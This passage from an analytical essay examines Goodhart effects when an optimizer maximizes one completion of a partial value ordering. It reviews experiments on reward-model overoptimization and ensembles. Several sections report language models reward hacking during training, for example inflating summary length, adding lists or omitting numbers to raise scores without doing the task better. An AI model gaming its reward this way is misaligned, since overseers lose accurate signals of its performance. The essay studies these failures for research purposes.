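When s and p are independent, maximizing u can't lower the expected value of s below its average. A higher s always makes it easier for the total to pass the threshold, so selection either favours high values of s or has no effect on s. If q is also independent, the expected share lost is at most 1. The result can therefore be worse than the default on average only if the size of the disagreement depends on how good the option is.

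El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case in their worst-case theorem, with v as the goal and u as the measure of it. No option scores above zero under v, the average is −1, and worse options are exponentially rarer. At every level of v, the gap u − v averages zero and has the same small variance ε². The correlation between u and v is 1/√(1 + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so u looks like an excellent substitute for v.

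The only irregularity is that the gap has a slightly heavier tail where v is lower. The chance that the gap exceeds a large x shrinks like 1/x⁴ for options that v rates near 0, and like 1/x³·¹ for options that v rates at −9. Options at −9 are about 8,000 times rarer than options near 0, but at a u score of one million, the heavier tail multiplies their relative frequency by about 250,000, ignoring constant factors. Among options with that score, those at −9 are therefore about thirty times as common as those near 0. As the u score rises further, options with even lower v become the most common, and the expected value of v falls without limit.

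The best possible gain over the average option is 1 under v, so the share lost also grows without limit and claims 2 and 3 both hold. The theorem proves that such pairs of functions exist, but not that they are typical. Their existence means that a high correlation between two completions, even with no bias at any level of v, doesn't show that maximizing one is safe for the other.

Even without heavy tails, optimizing u can fail to produce high v if the error in u depends on v. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, v is normally distributed, and u equals v except when v is between −1 and 1, where u is v plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest u scores come from this middle band, because options with average v and large positive noise are more common than options with extremely high v. The expected v of the chosen option therefore stays at or below about 1, however hard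 the optimizer searches.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. They compare two functions that estimate the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds and differ only in how strongly past content affects tastes. Across 100,000 random versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the functions was 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the first function scored 986 on the second, where the highest score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems. But completions of a partial ordering may well differ in the same way, by one number that nobody has a good reason to set at a particular value.

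### Finding out which tail is heavier

With an ordinary proxy, nobody can calculate the true goal, so its tail is hard to study. But someone who has written down several admissible functions can calculate all of them for every option. The most direct test is to draw samples of increasing size, select the best option under u each time, and record its score under v. If the average v score keeps rising, the private tail isn't yet a problem at that scale. If it levels off or falls, more search will probably lower it. This test also detects dependence that examining each tail separately could miss.

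In the additive model, subtracting v from u cancels the shared part and leaves p − q. If the largest values of this difference are about as large as the largest values of u, the highest u scores come mainly from disagreement.

When only one function is available, Cunningham's formula provides a weaker test. If s is normal, then wherever a plot of the log density of the u scores bends upwards, the expected s falls as the score rises. The test depends on s being normal, and it needs enough high scores to show the shape of the curve.

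Statisticians also use quantile plots and the Hill estimator to judge tails. A quantile plot compares the data with a known distribution, such as the normal. If the data have a heavier tail, their extreme values are larger than that distribution would produce. The Hill estimator measures how widely spread the largest values are on a logarithmic scale, and it should settle at a stable value if the tail follows a power law. Kwa and colleagues applied both tools to reward models, learned functions that score a language model's answers. One reward model's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but the evidence was less clear on random strings of text.

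They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best result scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. This suggests a light tail, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. A light tail in the total score is also only indirect evidence about the error, which they think is probably not independent of quality.

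A sample of options cannot establish what a much larger search will find. A kind of option that appears once in a million draws will probably be missing from a sample of 10,000, yet it may determine the result of a search over a billion. Strictly speaking, a finite set of options has no heavy tail, because some option has the highest score. The practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that the optimizer can reach.

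Evidence from other fields suggests that large disagreements are more common than a normal distribution implies. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other sciences. Differences between measurements of the same quantity had heavy tails relative to their stated uncertainties. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as under a normal distribution. These were disagreements about facts, so they are at best an analogy for disagreements about value.

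A heavy tail in the disagreement is also not enough, because the benefits that both functions recognize may have a heavier tail. Cunningham's example of online experiments shows why the two tails can be hard to compare. The real effects of changes to a website are probably heavy-tailed and sampling noise is close to normal, so a very large measured effect would be believable if noise were the only source of error. But mistakes in setting up an experiment have an even heavier tail than real effects, so a reported improvement of 50% is more likely to come from a mistake than from a real improvement.

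Changing the scale of u doesn't remove the problem. Taking the cube root of every u score makes the tail much lighter, but the same option still has the highest score. To change which option wins, someone has to limit the private part before adding it to the shared part. This can be sensible, for example when a function gives unlimited credit for one easily measured benefit. But it replaces u with a different function, and the partial ordering may give no reason to prefer the new one. A limit can also discard something that matters. In a stock-trading system, an example Kwa and colleagues mention, limiting the reward would remove any incentive to take account of very large gains and losses.

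## Leaving familiar cases: extremal Goodhart without a true target

A sample shows how two admissible functions compare on the kinds of options it contains. A powerful optimizer may bring about other kinds of outcomes, on which the two functions compare quite differently. Researchers call the resulting failure extremal Goodhart, but usually define it for a proxy and a true goal. A partial ordering has several completions and no true goal, so the definition needs some adapting.

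### How regressional and extremal Goodhart differ

Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies, the measurable objectives people optimize in place of what they want, tend to become worse measures of it when optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands a taxonomy of four types that Garrabrant had proposed earlier. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise just from selecting among options.

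In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, as in the earlier model with normal distributions. The chosen option usually scores higher on the proxy than on the goal, but it is still the best choice in expectation, and more search still helps.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the target is different where the proxy takes extreme values. Height and skill at basketball illustrate both this and regressional Goodhart. In the regressional case, the tallest professional is usually not the best one, because skill depends on much besides height. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, illustrates the extremal case. He needed leg braces to walk, although a line fitted to the heights and skills of ordinary players would have predicted that he was superb at basketball.

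Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of extremal Goodhart. One is model insufficiency, where a simple model is accurate in the observed region but omits terms that matter elsewhere. The village's crowding term is one such term, since a council that had only approved a few hundred homes would hardly notice it. The other cause is a change of regime, where a different process governs the unobserved region. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even a correct model of that layer fails higher up.

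A limit on what is possible can have the same effect, as an example in Garrabrant's original taxonomy shows. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose u and v are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and only options with u² + v² ≤ 25 exist. This limit excludes about 3 options in 10,000, so a sample of ordinary size would barely reveal it. As the search moves to higher u, the expected value of v rises to a peak of about 3, when u is about 3.5, and then falls, because an option can't score very high on both. At u = 4.5, v can't exceed 2.2, and at the highest possible u, 5, v is 0.

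The average option also scores 0 under v, and the best possible v score is 5, so the share lost reaches 1. Without the limit, the share lost would have stayed at 0.1 no matter how many options the optimizer searched.

### Several completions and no true goal

In Manheim and Garrabrant's setting, someone has a goal that assigns a number to every state of the world, and optimizes a proxy because they don't know the goal fully. Learning more about the goal would let them improve the proxy. A partial ordering has no such goal, and any completion can take the role of the proxy or the goal. If u and v are both admissible, the same calculation as above shows how much an optimizer of u loses under v, but neither function is mistaken.

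A difference between u and v is harmless if it stays small everywhere. Suppose that, in suitable units, the two never differ by more than ε on any available option. As before, let x_u and x_v be the best options under each function. Then

**v(x_u) ≥ u(x_u) − ε ≥ u(x_v) − ε ≥ v(x_v) − 2ε.**

The first and last steps use the bound on the difference between u and v, and the middle step holds because x_u is the best option under u. So x_u scores at most 2ε below the best option under v, however many options the optimizer searches. Therefore u and v can disagree seriously only if the difference between them grows large somewhere among the options the optimizer can reach.

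Agreement on familiar cases doesn't prevent such growth. Suppose people have scored four familiar cases, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and u fits those scores exactly. So does

v(x) = u(x) + 0.01 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

Between 0 and 3, the two functions differ by at most 0.01. At x = 5 they differ by 1.2, and at x = 10 by 50.4. Changing the coefficient from 0.01 to −0.01 fits the familiar scores equally well but reverses the sign of the difference. An analyst might prefer u because it is simpler, but the people who scored the cases never expressed that preference. A partial ordering constrains the functions even less, because it contains comparisons instead of scores.

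Functions that agree on familiar cases can also disagree elsewhere because the familiar cases don't vary enough. Suppose two good things, a and b, have always occurred in equal amounts. Then wa + (1 − w)b gives the same score for every weight w, and no number of familiar cases will reveal which w somebody has in mind. The weight starts to matter once an optimizer can produce a without b. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the related worry that training may give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high reward on the training cases.

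### Moral theories beyond ordinary cases

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander applies this idea first to the word "happiness" and then to morality. A child might learn the word from two examples, a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Satisfaction with life, positive emotion and a sense of meaning are probably all high for the millionaire and low for the prisoner, so the examples don't determine which of them the word refers to. The three differ in international surveys, where Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. Two people with different concepts of happiness might agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and never notice that their concepts differ.

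Alexander thinks moral theories have a similar history. People judge a theory plausible when it fits ordinary cases, so the surviving theories all imply that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He suggests that at the extremes, utilitarianism implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality implies that we should sing songs of praise forever.

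Alexander also doubts that "tails coming apart" is the right description. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, so choosing by grip loses little arm strength. But to a religious believer, a universe of drugged rats is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. In the terms used here, the share lost is small for grip and arm strength but above 1 for the moral theories. Alexander compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track through several stations and then run to opposite ends of the region. He adds that he follows several lines at once, so both destinations repel him.

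That reaction makes it hard to use his examples as evidence of silence. If someone ranks the universe of drugged rats below the world as it is, their ordering isn't silent about how the two compare. A utilitarian function that puts the rats' universe at the top reverses that judgement, so it isn't admissible, and an optimizer that maximizes an admissible function wouldn't choose that universe while the present world was available. The examples therefore show that simple theories contradict people's judgements about extremes, not that people lack such judgements.

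A defender of Alexander could reply that revulsion at strange outcomes is itself a habit learned from ordinary cases and deserves little weight in strange ones. Without that verdict, the ordering again leaves those outcomes unranked. How much of the extreme region is unranked therefore depends partly on how far people trust their reactions to things nobody has experienced. Alexander limits the problem to people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions can say that at most one line leads to the right place.

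### Steiner's Relative Goodhart

In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner gives another reason to do without a true goal. An AI system that learns what people value by observing them must decide which physical object counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the person's preferences to new contexts. Different decisions lead to different inferred values, and Steiner thinks no single set of decisions is privileged.

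He calls the usual comparison between inferred values and a person's true values "Absolute Goodhart", and a comparison of inferred values only with one another "Relative Goodhart". In Relative Goodhart, the arguments that a proxy will diverge from the true values become arguments that reasonable inferences about the same person's values will diverge from each other.

A commenter on the sequence objected that these difficulties concern finding a good description of someone's values and don't prove that none exists. The commenter also argued that Goodhart's law is an impossibility result, and that if optimization fails even when a true goal exists, doubting that the goal exists can't make the problem easier. The objection doesn't undermine the translation, because two completions that fit the familiar judgements can diverge elsewhere whether or not one of them is correct.

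Steiner also argues that the whole notion of human preference breaks down in the region where the inferences disagree, and that this makes the region a bad place to go. Describing people as having beliefs and desires works in ordinary surroundings, but an optimizer could change the surroundings or the people until the description no longer worked. He does not think the region hides a wonderful world that humans cannot yet understand.

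A breakdown of preference is different from silence in the ordering. When an ordering is silent, each admissible function still gives a definite number, but the numbers conflict. There may be no function that describes a person well once their preferences break down. An optimizer might reach silence without reaching breakdown. Steiner's example is whether people should have their minds copied into computers by a process that destroys their brains. He thinks someone's feelings about this might depend on the order in which they had read certain books. Such a person would still have recognizable preferences about many other things.

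Calling the breakdown bad also requires a standard, and the functions that describe ordinary preferences can't provide one in unfamiliar cases. Steiner appeals to preferences about preferences, such as a wish that nobody infer one's values from bizarre situations. He accepts that this is circular, because an AI system must also infer those higher preferences. His appeal offers a reason for caution that people could endorse, but it doesn't rank the unfamiliar outcomes.

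In a comment on Steiner's sequence, Steve Byrnes pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially when people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes may then be impossible. He also suggested that people trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative. Steiner disagreed, saying he would not trust his own judgement in situations selected because they made his judgements strange. Byrnes agreed that adversarially chosen situations are a serious problem.

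Distance from past experience is by itself a poor measure of how much the admissible functions disagree. A new vaccine may work in an unprecedented way, but people value it for a familiar reason, which is that it prevents deaths. All admissible functions may well rank it above the default. Searching a vast range of outcomes for the highest value of u is more dangerous, because it favours outcomes where u is high for reasons that other functions don't share. Staying near familiar cases is one possible choice rule, but it would exclude outcomes like the vaccine.

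### Do human value systems condemn one another?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far the argument extends. In his version, a slightly wrong utility function correlates with the right one over a small range of options but not over a much larger one, so an outcome that maximizes the wrong function over the larger range is worth no more than one chosen at random. He presents this as an imprecise sketch of the reasoning behind the claim, associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human value is fragile.

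If the sketch is right, the share lost depends on how a random outcome compares with the default. Let r be the average value of a random outcome under v. Then

**L = 1 + [v(d) − r] / [v(x_v) − v(d)].**

L exceeds 1 whenever a random outcome is worse than the default, so claim 3 holds for anyone who prefers the present world to a random arrangement of matter. In the example with the limit u² + v² ≤ 25, v also returns to its average at the highest u, but without the limit v keeps rising as u increases.

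Carlsmith observes that the sketch is not restricted to AI systems. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include one without boredom, where people repeat a single optimal experience, and one where people live in machines that simulate a good life. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept futures like these. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They share many habits of thought, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might reject each other's best futures. Someone who changes slightly after reading a book could disagree with their earlier self in the same way.

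He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks many of the assumptions behind it are questionable, and that a great many humans would produce futures far better than a random one. But he argues that anyone who uses extremal Goodhart as an argument against AI systems needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to other people. Part of his answer is that people have never needed to agree about the best possible universe, because laws, incentives and rival powers prevent any one person from choosing it.

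A commenter replied to Carlsmith that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. This argument works against a general fear of different values but is less relevant to extreme optimization, because no human has the power to rearrange the universe. The commenter allowed that AI systems hostile to humans, or inclined to band together against them, could be different.

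### Where shared cases do not lead to divergence

In a later essay on value fragility, Carlsmith separates two claims that his earlier discussion had combined. The first, fragility, is that slightly different values, when optimized intensely, lead to futures that are poor by each other's standards. The second is that people who start with slightly different psychologies will still have different values after reflection. Either can be true without the other. Fragility would do no harm between people who all converged on the same values, and if fragility were false, people whose values still differed could live happily in one another's best futures.

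He finds simple counterexamples to fragility as a universal claim. One uses the functions "make at least one paperclip" and "make as many paperclips as possible". Maximizing the second fully satisfies the first, so the share lost is 0. An optimizer of the first may stop after one paperclip, which loses nearly all the value under the second. Values that focus on avoiding suffering are another exception, because most arrangements of matter contain no suffering. In both cases the functions differ greatly, yet at least one of them loses little value when the other is optimized.

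Some verdicts may also extend to the extremes. Suppose the ordering ranks every outcome that contains torture below the default. Every admissible function must do the same, so as long as the default is available, no optimizer of such a function will choose an outcome with torture. The verdict leaves the functions free to disagree about everything else. How far it extends also depends on the concept of torture, which people learned from human cases. The functions may disagree about whether that concept covers the treatment of some future kind of mind.

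Saturation could help too, but not on its own. A value saturates when further resources add little to it. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and u gains 0.99 from the first unit spent on its aims, plus 0.01 spread evenly over all 100 units. Let v have the same form for different aims, and let the default be that nobody spends anything. Maximizing u still takes all 100 units, since even the last one adds 0.0001. This leaves nothing for v, so the share lost is 1.

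Now suppose the optimizer gives v a small weight. Moving one unit from u's aims to v's lowers u by 0.0001 and raises v by 0.9901, so a weight on v of just over one ten-thousandth is enough to justify the move. The share of v's value that is lost then falls from 1 to about 0.01. Carlsmith calls this kind of concern "niceness" and thinks it could easily make fragility false when values are easy to satisfy. Earlier, he pointed out that if human values saturate enough to avoid conflict, someone might build AI systems whose values do too. If both functions instead rose by the same amount with every unit, v's aims would receive nothing until v's weight was at least as large as u's.

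Reflection might lead people to the same values before any of this matters. Carlsmith challenges that hope by quoting Yudkowsky's argument that a false belief leads to predictions that turn out wrong, but nothing comparable corrects a utility function. Two people could each reflect carefully, remove every inconsistency, and still end up with different values. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about AI systems, and Carlsmith asks which part of it doesn't apply to humans.

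He calls convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In a later essay he is more hopeful, though he is only guessing. He expects small variations on a single person to reach the same values in many cases, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures very good. Convergence would narrow U by excluding functions that people abandon on reflection, but it could come too late if the optimizer has already acted.

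### What would measure the divergence

Carlsmith writes that belief in fragile value rests mainly on vivid examples and abstract arguments, neither of which establishes when value is fragile. Direct evidence would have to show how disagreement grows with optimization. Researchers could recruit people who agree on a large set of everyday comparisons, fit a function to each person's answers, and search for outcomes that score highly under one person's function. The others would compare these outcomes with the default outcome and with outcomes found using their own functions. Repeating the search over wider and wider ranges would show how quickly agreement declines.

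The search is essential because researchers who invented strange scenarios themselves would measure reactions to novelty, and an optimizer's choices might be much better or worse than the invented scenarios. Researchers would also need to ask each person the same questions twice, because some apparent disagreement is just people answering inconsistently. A third round after discussion and reflection would test whether judgements converge.

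Researchers could use gambles to calculate the share lost from the answers. Suppose a person who accepts v finds x_u exactly as good as a lottery that gives x_v with probability p and the default otherwise. Then the share lost is 1 − p. If x_u is worse than the default, researchers can instead find the probability q at which the person considers the default exactly as good as a lottery that gives x_v with probability q and x_u otherwise. The share lost is then 1/(1 − q). For example, if a person prefers the default to this lottery only when the chance of x_v is below 90%, the share lost is 10. Someone who can't settle on any probability has a gap in their ordering, which is also worth recording.

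The competing views predict different results. Alexander's train lines imply close agreement over a wide range, after which the share lost rises rapidly to well above 1. If disagreement is only regressional, the share lost should stay roughly constant as the search widens. Saturation predicts that a small weight on other people's values will remove most of the loss, and convergence predicts that the loss will shrink after reflection. The happiness surveys are a small step toward testing these predictions, since they show that different measures select different winners. But they compare existing countries, not outcomes found by searching for the highest score on a measure, and a ranking of winners doesn't show how much is lost by choosing one over another.

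## What trained AI systems show

The three claims describe an optimizer that finds the highest-scoring option, but developers don't train language models in quite that way. They usually fit a reward model to human comparisons between pairs of answers, then use its scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model further. Both methods move the answers towards the top of the reward model's ranking, but neither reaches it.

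### Best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized training

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt. Let q be the probability that a fresh answer scores lower than some given answer. The given answer wins only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its original probability by nqⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this multiplier among the selected answers, which works out as

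**KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.**

The divergence is about 0.2 nats for n = 2, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It may be smaller if answers can repeat or tie.

Since q is at most 1, the multiplier is at most n. An answer with an original probability of one in a trillion can't rise above one in a billion when a program picks the best of 1,000, however high its score.

Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of an answer y, and r(y) for its reward. The ideal policy, meaning the set of answer probabilities with the highest average reward after the penalty, is

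**π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,**

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the penalized reward of any policy equals β ln Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

β determines how close the ideal policy comes to maximizing. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring answers remain.

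In the earlier model with normal distributions, this policy raises the expected value of u by 1/β and that of v by ρ/β, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). Both gains are therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and v plotted against that square root is a straight line if u and v differ only in this benign way.

### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted such graphs for GPT-3-family language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

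The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The a term is the straight line that the normal model predicts, and the b term bends it downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000.

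Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so greater capability didn't make the problem worse. But Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes.

At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A given number of nats of divergence therefore doesn't represent the same optimization power under both methods.

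Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. This supports claim 2 for a function and an imperfect copy of it. The experiment doesn't involve a gap in values, because the gold model scores every answer.

### Why the true reward can turn down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They drew a true reward function at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random function. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

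The proposed explanation is geometric. In these environments, a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then continues along it.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let x and y be frequencies that can't be negative and can't add up to more than 1. The proxy is 2x + y, the true reward is x + 2y, and the optimizer starts with both frequencies at zero. It first moves to x = 2/3, y = 1/3, which raises the true reward from 0 to 4/3. It can still increase the proxy by raising x and lowering y, so it moves to x = 1, y = 0. This raises the proxy from 5/3 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 4/3 to 1.

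The best possible true reward is 2, so the share lost rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Claim 2 holds during this decline, but claim 3 doesn't, because the result is still better than the starting point. Likewise, the falls that Karwowski and colleagues count are measured from the peak, so the agent may still end up well above where it began.

They also considered all reward functions within a given angle of the proxy, a set that resembles U, and stopped the optimizer when the next step would lower the reward under at least one of them. This prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the reward under most functions in the set would still have increased just past the stopping point.

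### Reward models that share their training data

An ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons is a closer stand-in for U. The models fit those comparisons about equally well but can differ elsewhere. They are not true completions, because they contradict many of the human verdicts.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The models in an ensemble differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They scored each answer by the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

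"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. The gold score never turned down when responses were selected by the ensemble's lowest score or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. It did turn down when responses were selected by the plain average and the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

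In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. So at least some of the harm came from answers that one reward model overrated and others did not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and more varied ensembles. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each pretrained model. In one task, summarizing Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, between about 66% and 71% depending on size.

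This table shows results for the largest of these reward models when one of them chooses the best of n summaries. Gains are measured relative to a random summary, and the comparison models come from a different pretraining run. The gains and the share lost are calculated from the average scores that Eisenstein and colleagues report.

| n | Gain by the chooser's own score | Gain by another model's score | Share lost | Same top choice |
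|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 0.24 | 26% |

As the search widens, the models select different summaries more often, and the difference in points more than triples, but the share lost doesn't change. The normal model predicts this pattern for a correlation of 0.76. Claim 2 holds only in absolute terms. Claim 3 fails on average because the other models also rate the selected summaries well above random ones.

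Choosing the best of 64 answers moves the model only 3.2 nats from where it started, and reinforcement learning moved it much further. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the answers became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained language models with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. On a helpful-dialogue task, training against a single small reward model gave a score of 0.64 with the strongest penalty, 1.43 with a moderate one and −0.35 with the weakest. Weakening the penalty can't lower the best score that training could have reached, so training must have lost a larger share of that best score with the weakest penalty than with the moderate one.

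At the weakest penalty, averaging five small reward models from different pretraining runs gave a score of 1.22 instead of −0.35. With the largest reward models, the score hardly fell even when only one model was used.

### Agreement in error

Silence was not the only cause of failure in these experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that reinforcement learning exaggerated and that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

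- In helpful dialogue, about half of the answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
- Those summaries also left out most numbers, which a more specific summary would have to get right.

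Averaging the ensemble members did not prevent any of this, because they agreed. If the ensemble were U, these changes would be unanimous improvements, so a rule that avoids disagreement would allow them. The ordering's silence doesn't explain this failure, and a perfect method for handling gaps in the ordering would not prevent it.

The failure shows that five reward functions are a poor substitute for all those consistent with the human comparisons. A smaller set leaves fewer pairs unranked, so an ensemble can rank pairs that the comparisons left open. For example, if slightly longer summaries tend to be better in the training data, that is consistent with a reward that keeps rising with length and with one that rises and then falls. If all five functions follow the first pattern, they will always rank the longer of two summaries higher. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend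 to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores of an ensemble's members can't by themselves reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives long answers an extra point. Long answers may really be a point better, or every member may have the same bias. The scores and the disagreement between members are the same in both cases.

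Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were as reliable as about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as reliable as 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

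They also tested five judges on grade-school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. About 3% of the model's answers were correct, so choosing by average score lost roughly 0.8 of the possible gain over choosing at random.

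No other way of combining the scores, including the cautious ones, picked correct answers detectably more often than the plain average. Using five judges instead of one raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The language model was weak and this was a single task, so stronger systems may give different results.

### Noise, or no answer?

Members of an ensemble can also disagree for reasons unrelated to gaps in human values. Two reward models may score a summary differently because each learned from the same data in a different random order. More data or a larger model could resolve this disagreement, but no amount of data can show which of two options is better if people's values don't rank them.

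The experiments with gold models assume that there is a right answer. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, those labels were wrong by construction, and an average of several ensemble members could come closer to the truth. They chose this amount of noise because human annotators usually agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, but some may come from different values. Where there is no right answer, the average of the members is just another way to complete the partial ordering.

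Reward models also cannot represent two options as unranked. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Suppose annotators split evenly between the careers in law and music, and 90% of them prefer law with the raise to law without it. The reward model will score law and music equally and add about 2.2 points for the raise. It will predict that 90% of annotators would choose law with the raise over music, whereas on Raz's view the small raise leaves the two careers unranked.

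If the annotators never directly compared music to law with the raise, every member of the ensemble will probably make this prediction. The members then agree on a pair on which the ordering is silent, and collecting more comparisons of the original kinds would only make their predictions more confident. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore overstate the ordering's silence because of noise, or understate it because the members share the same structure.

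Afrin and Shihab also compared two more judges, from different model families, and this result is more relevant to the question about values. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems, where answers are right or wrong, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. This could be because open-ended prompts have less of a right answer to find, or because at least one judge is bad at evaluating open-ended writing.

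### Restraint in the training of reasoning models

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious start makes later optimization less safe. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They used three values of β, a setting that keeps the model closer to the original when it is higher. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on maths problems.

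| β | Reward hacking | Disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. It is measured here as the total amount by which the reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded accuracy. If the result is right, more conservative training led the model to answers on which the reward models' scores differed more.

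The evidence is weak, however. The experiment tested only three settings, and it didn't isolate the effect of a cautious start because a higher β also strengthened the penalty in the later stage. Reward lagged behind accuracy for most of the training, and the measure counts only the times when it didn't.

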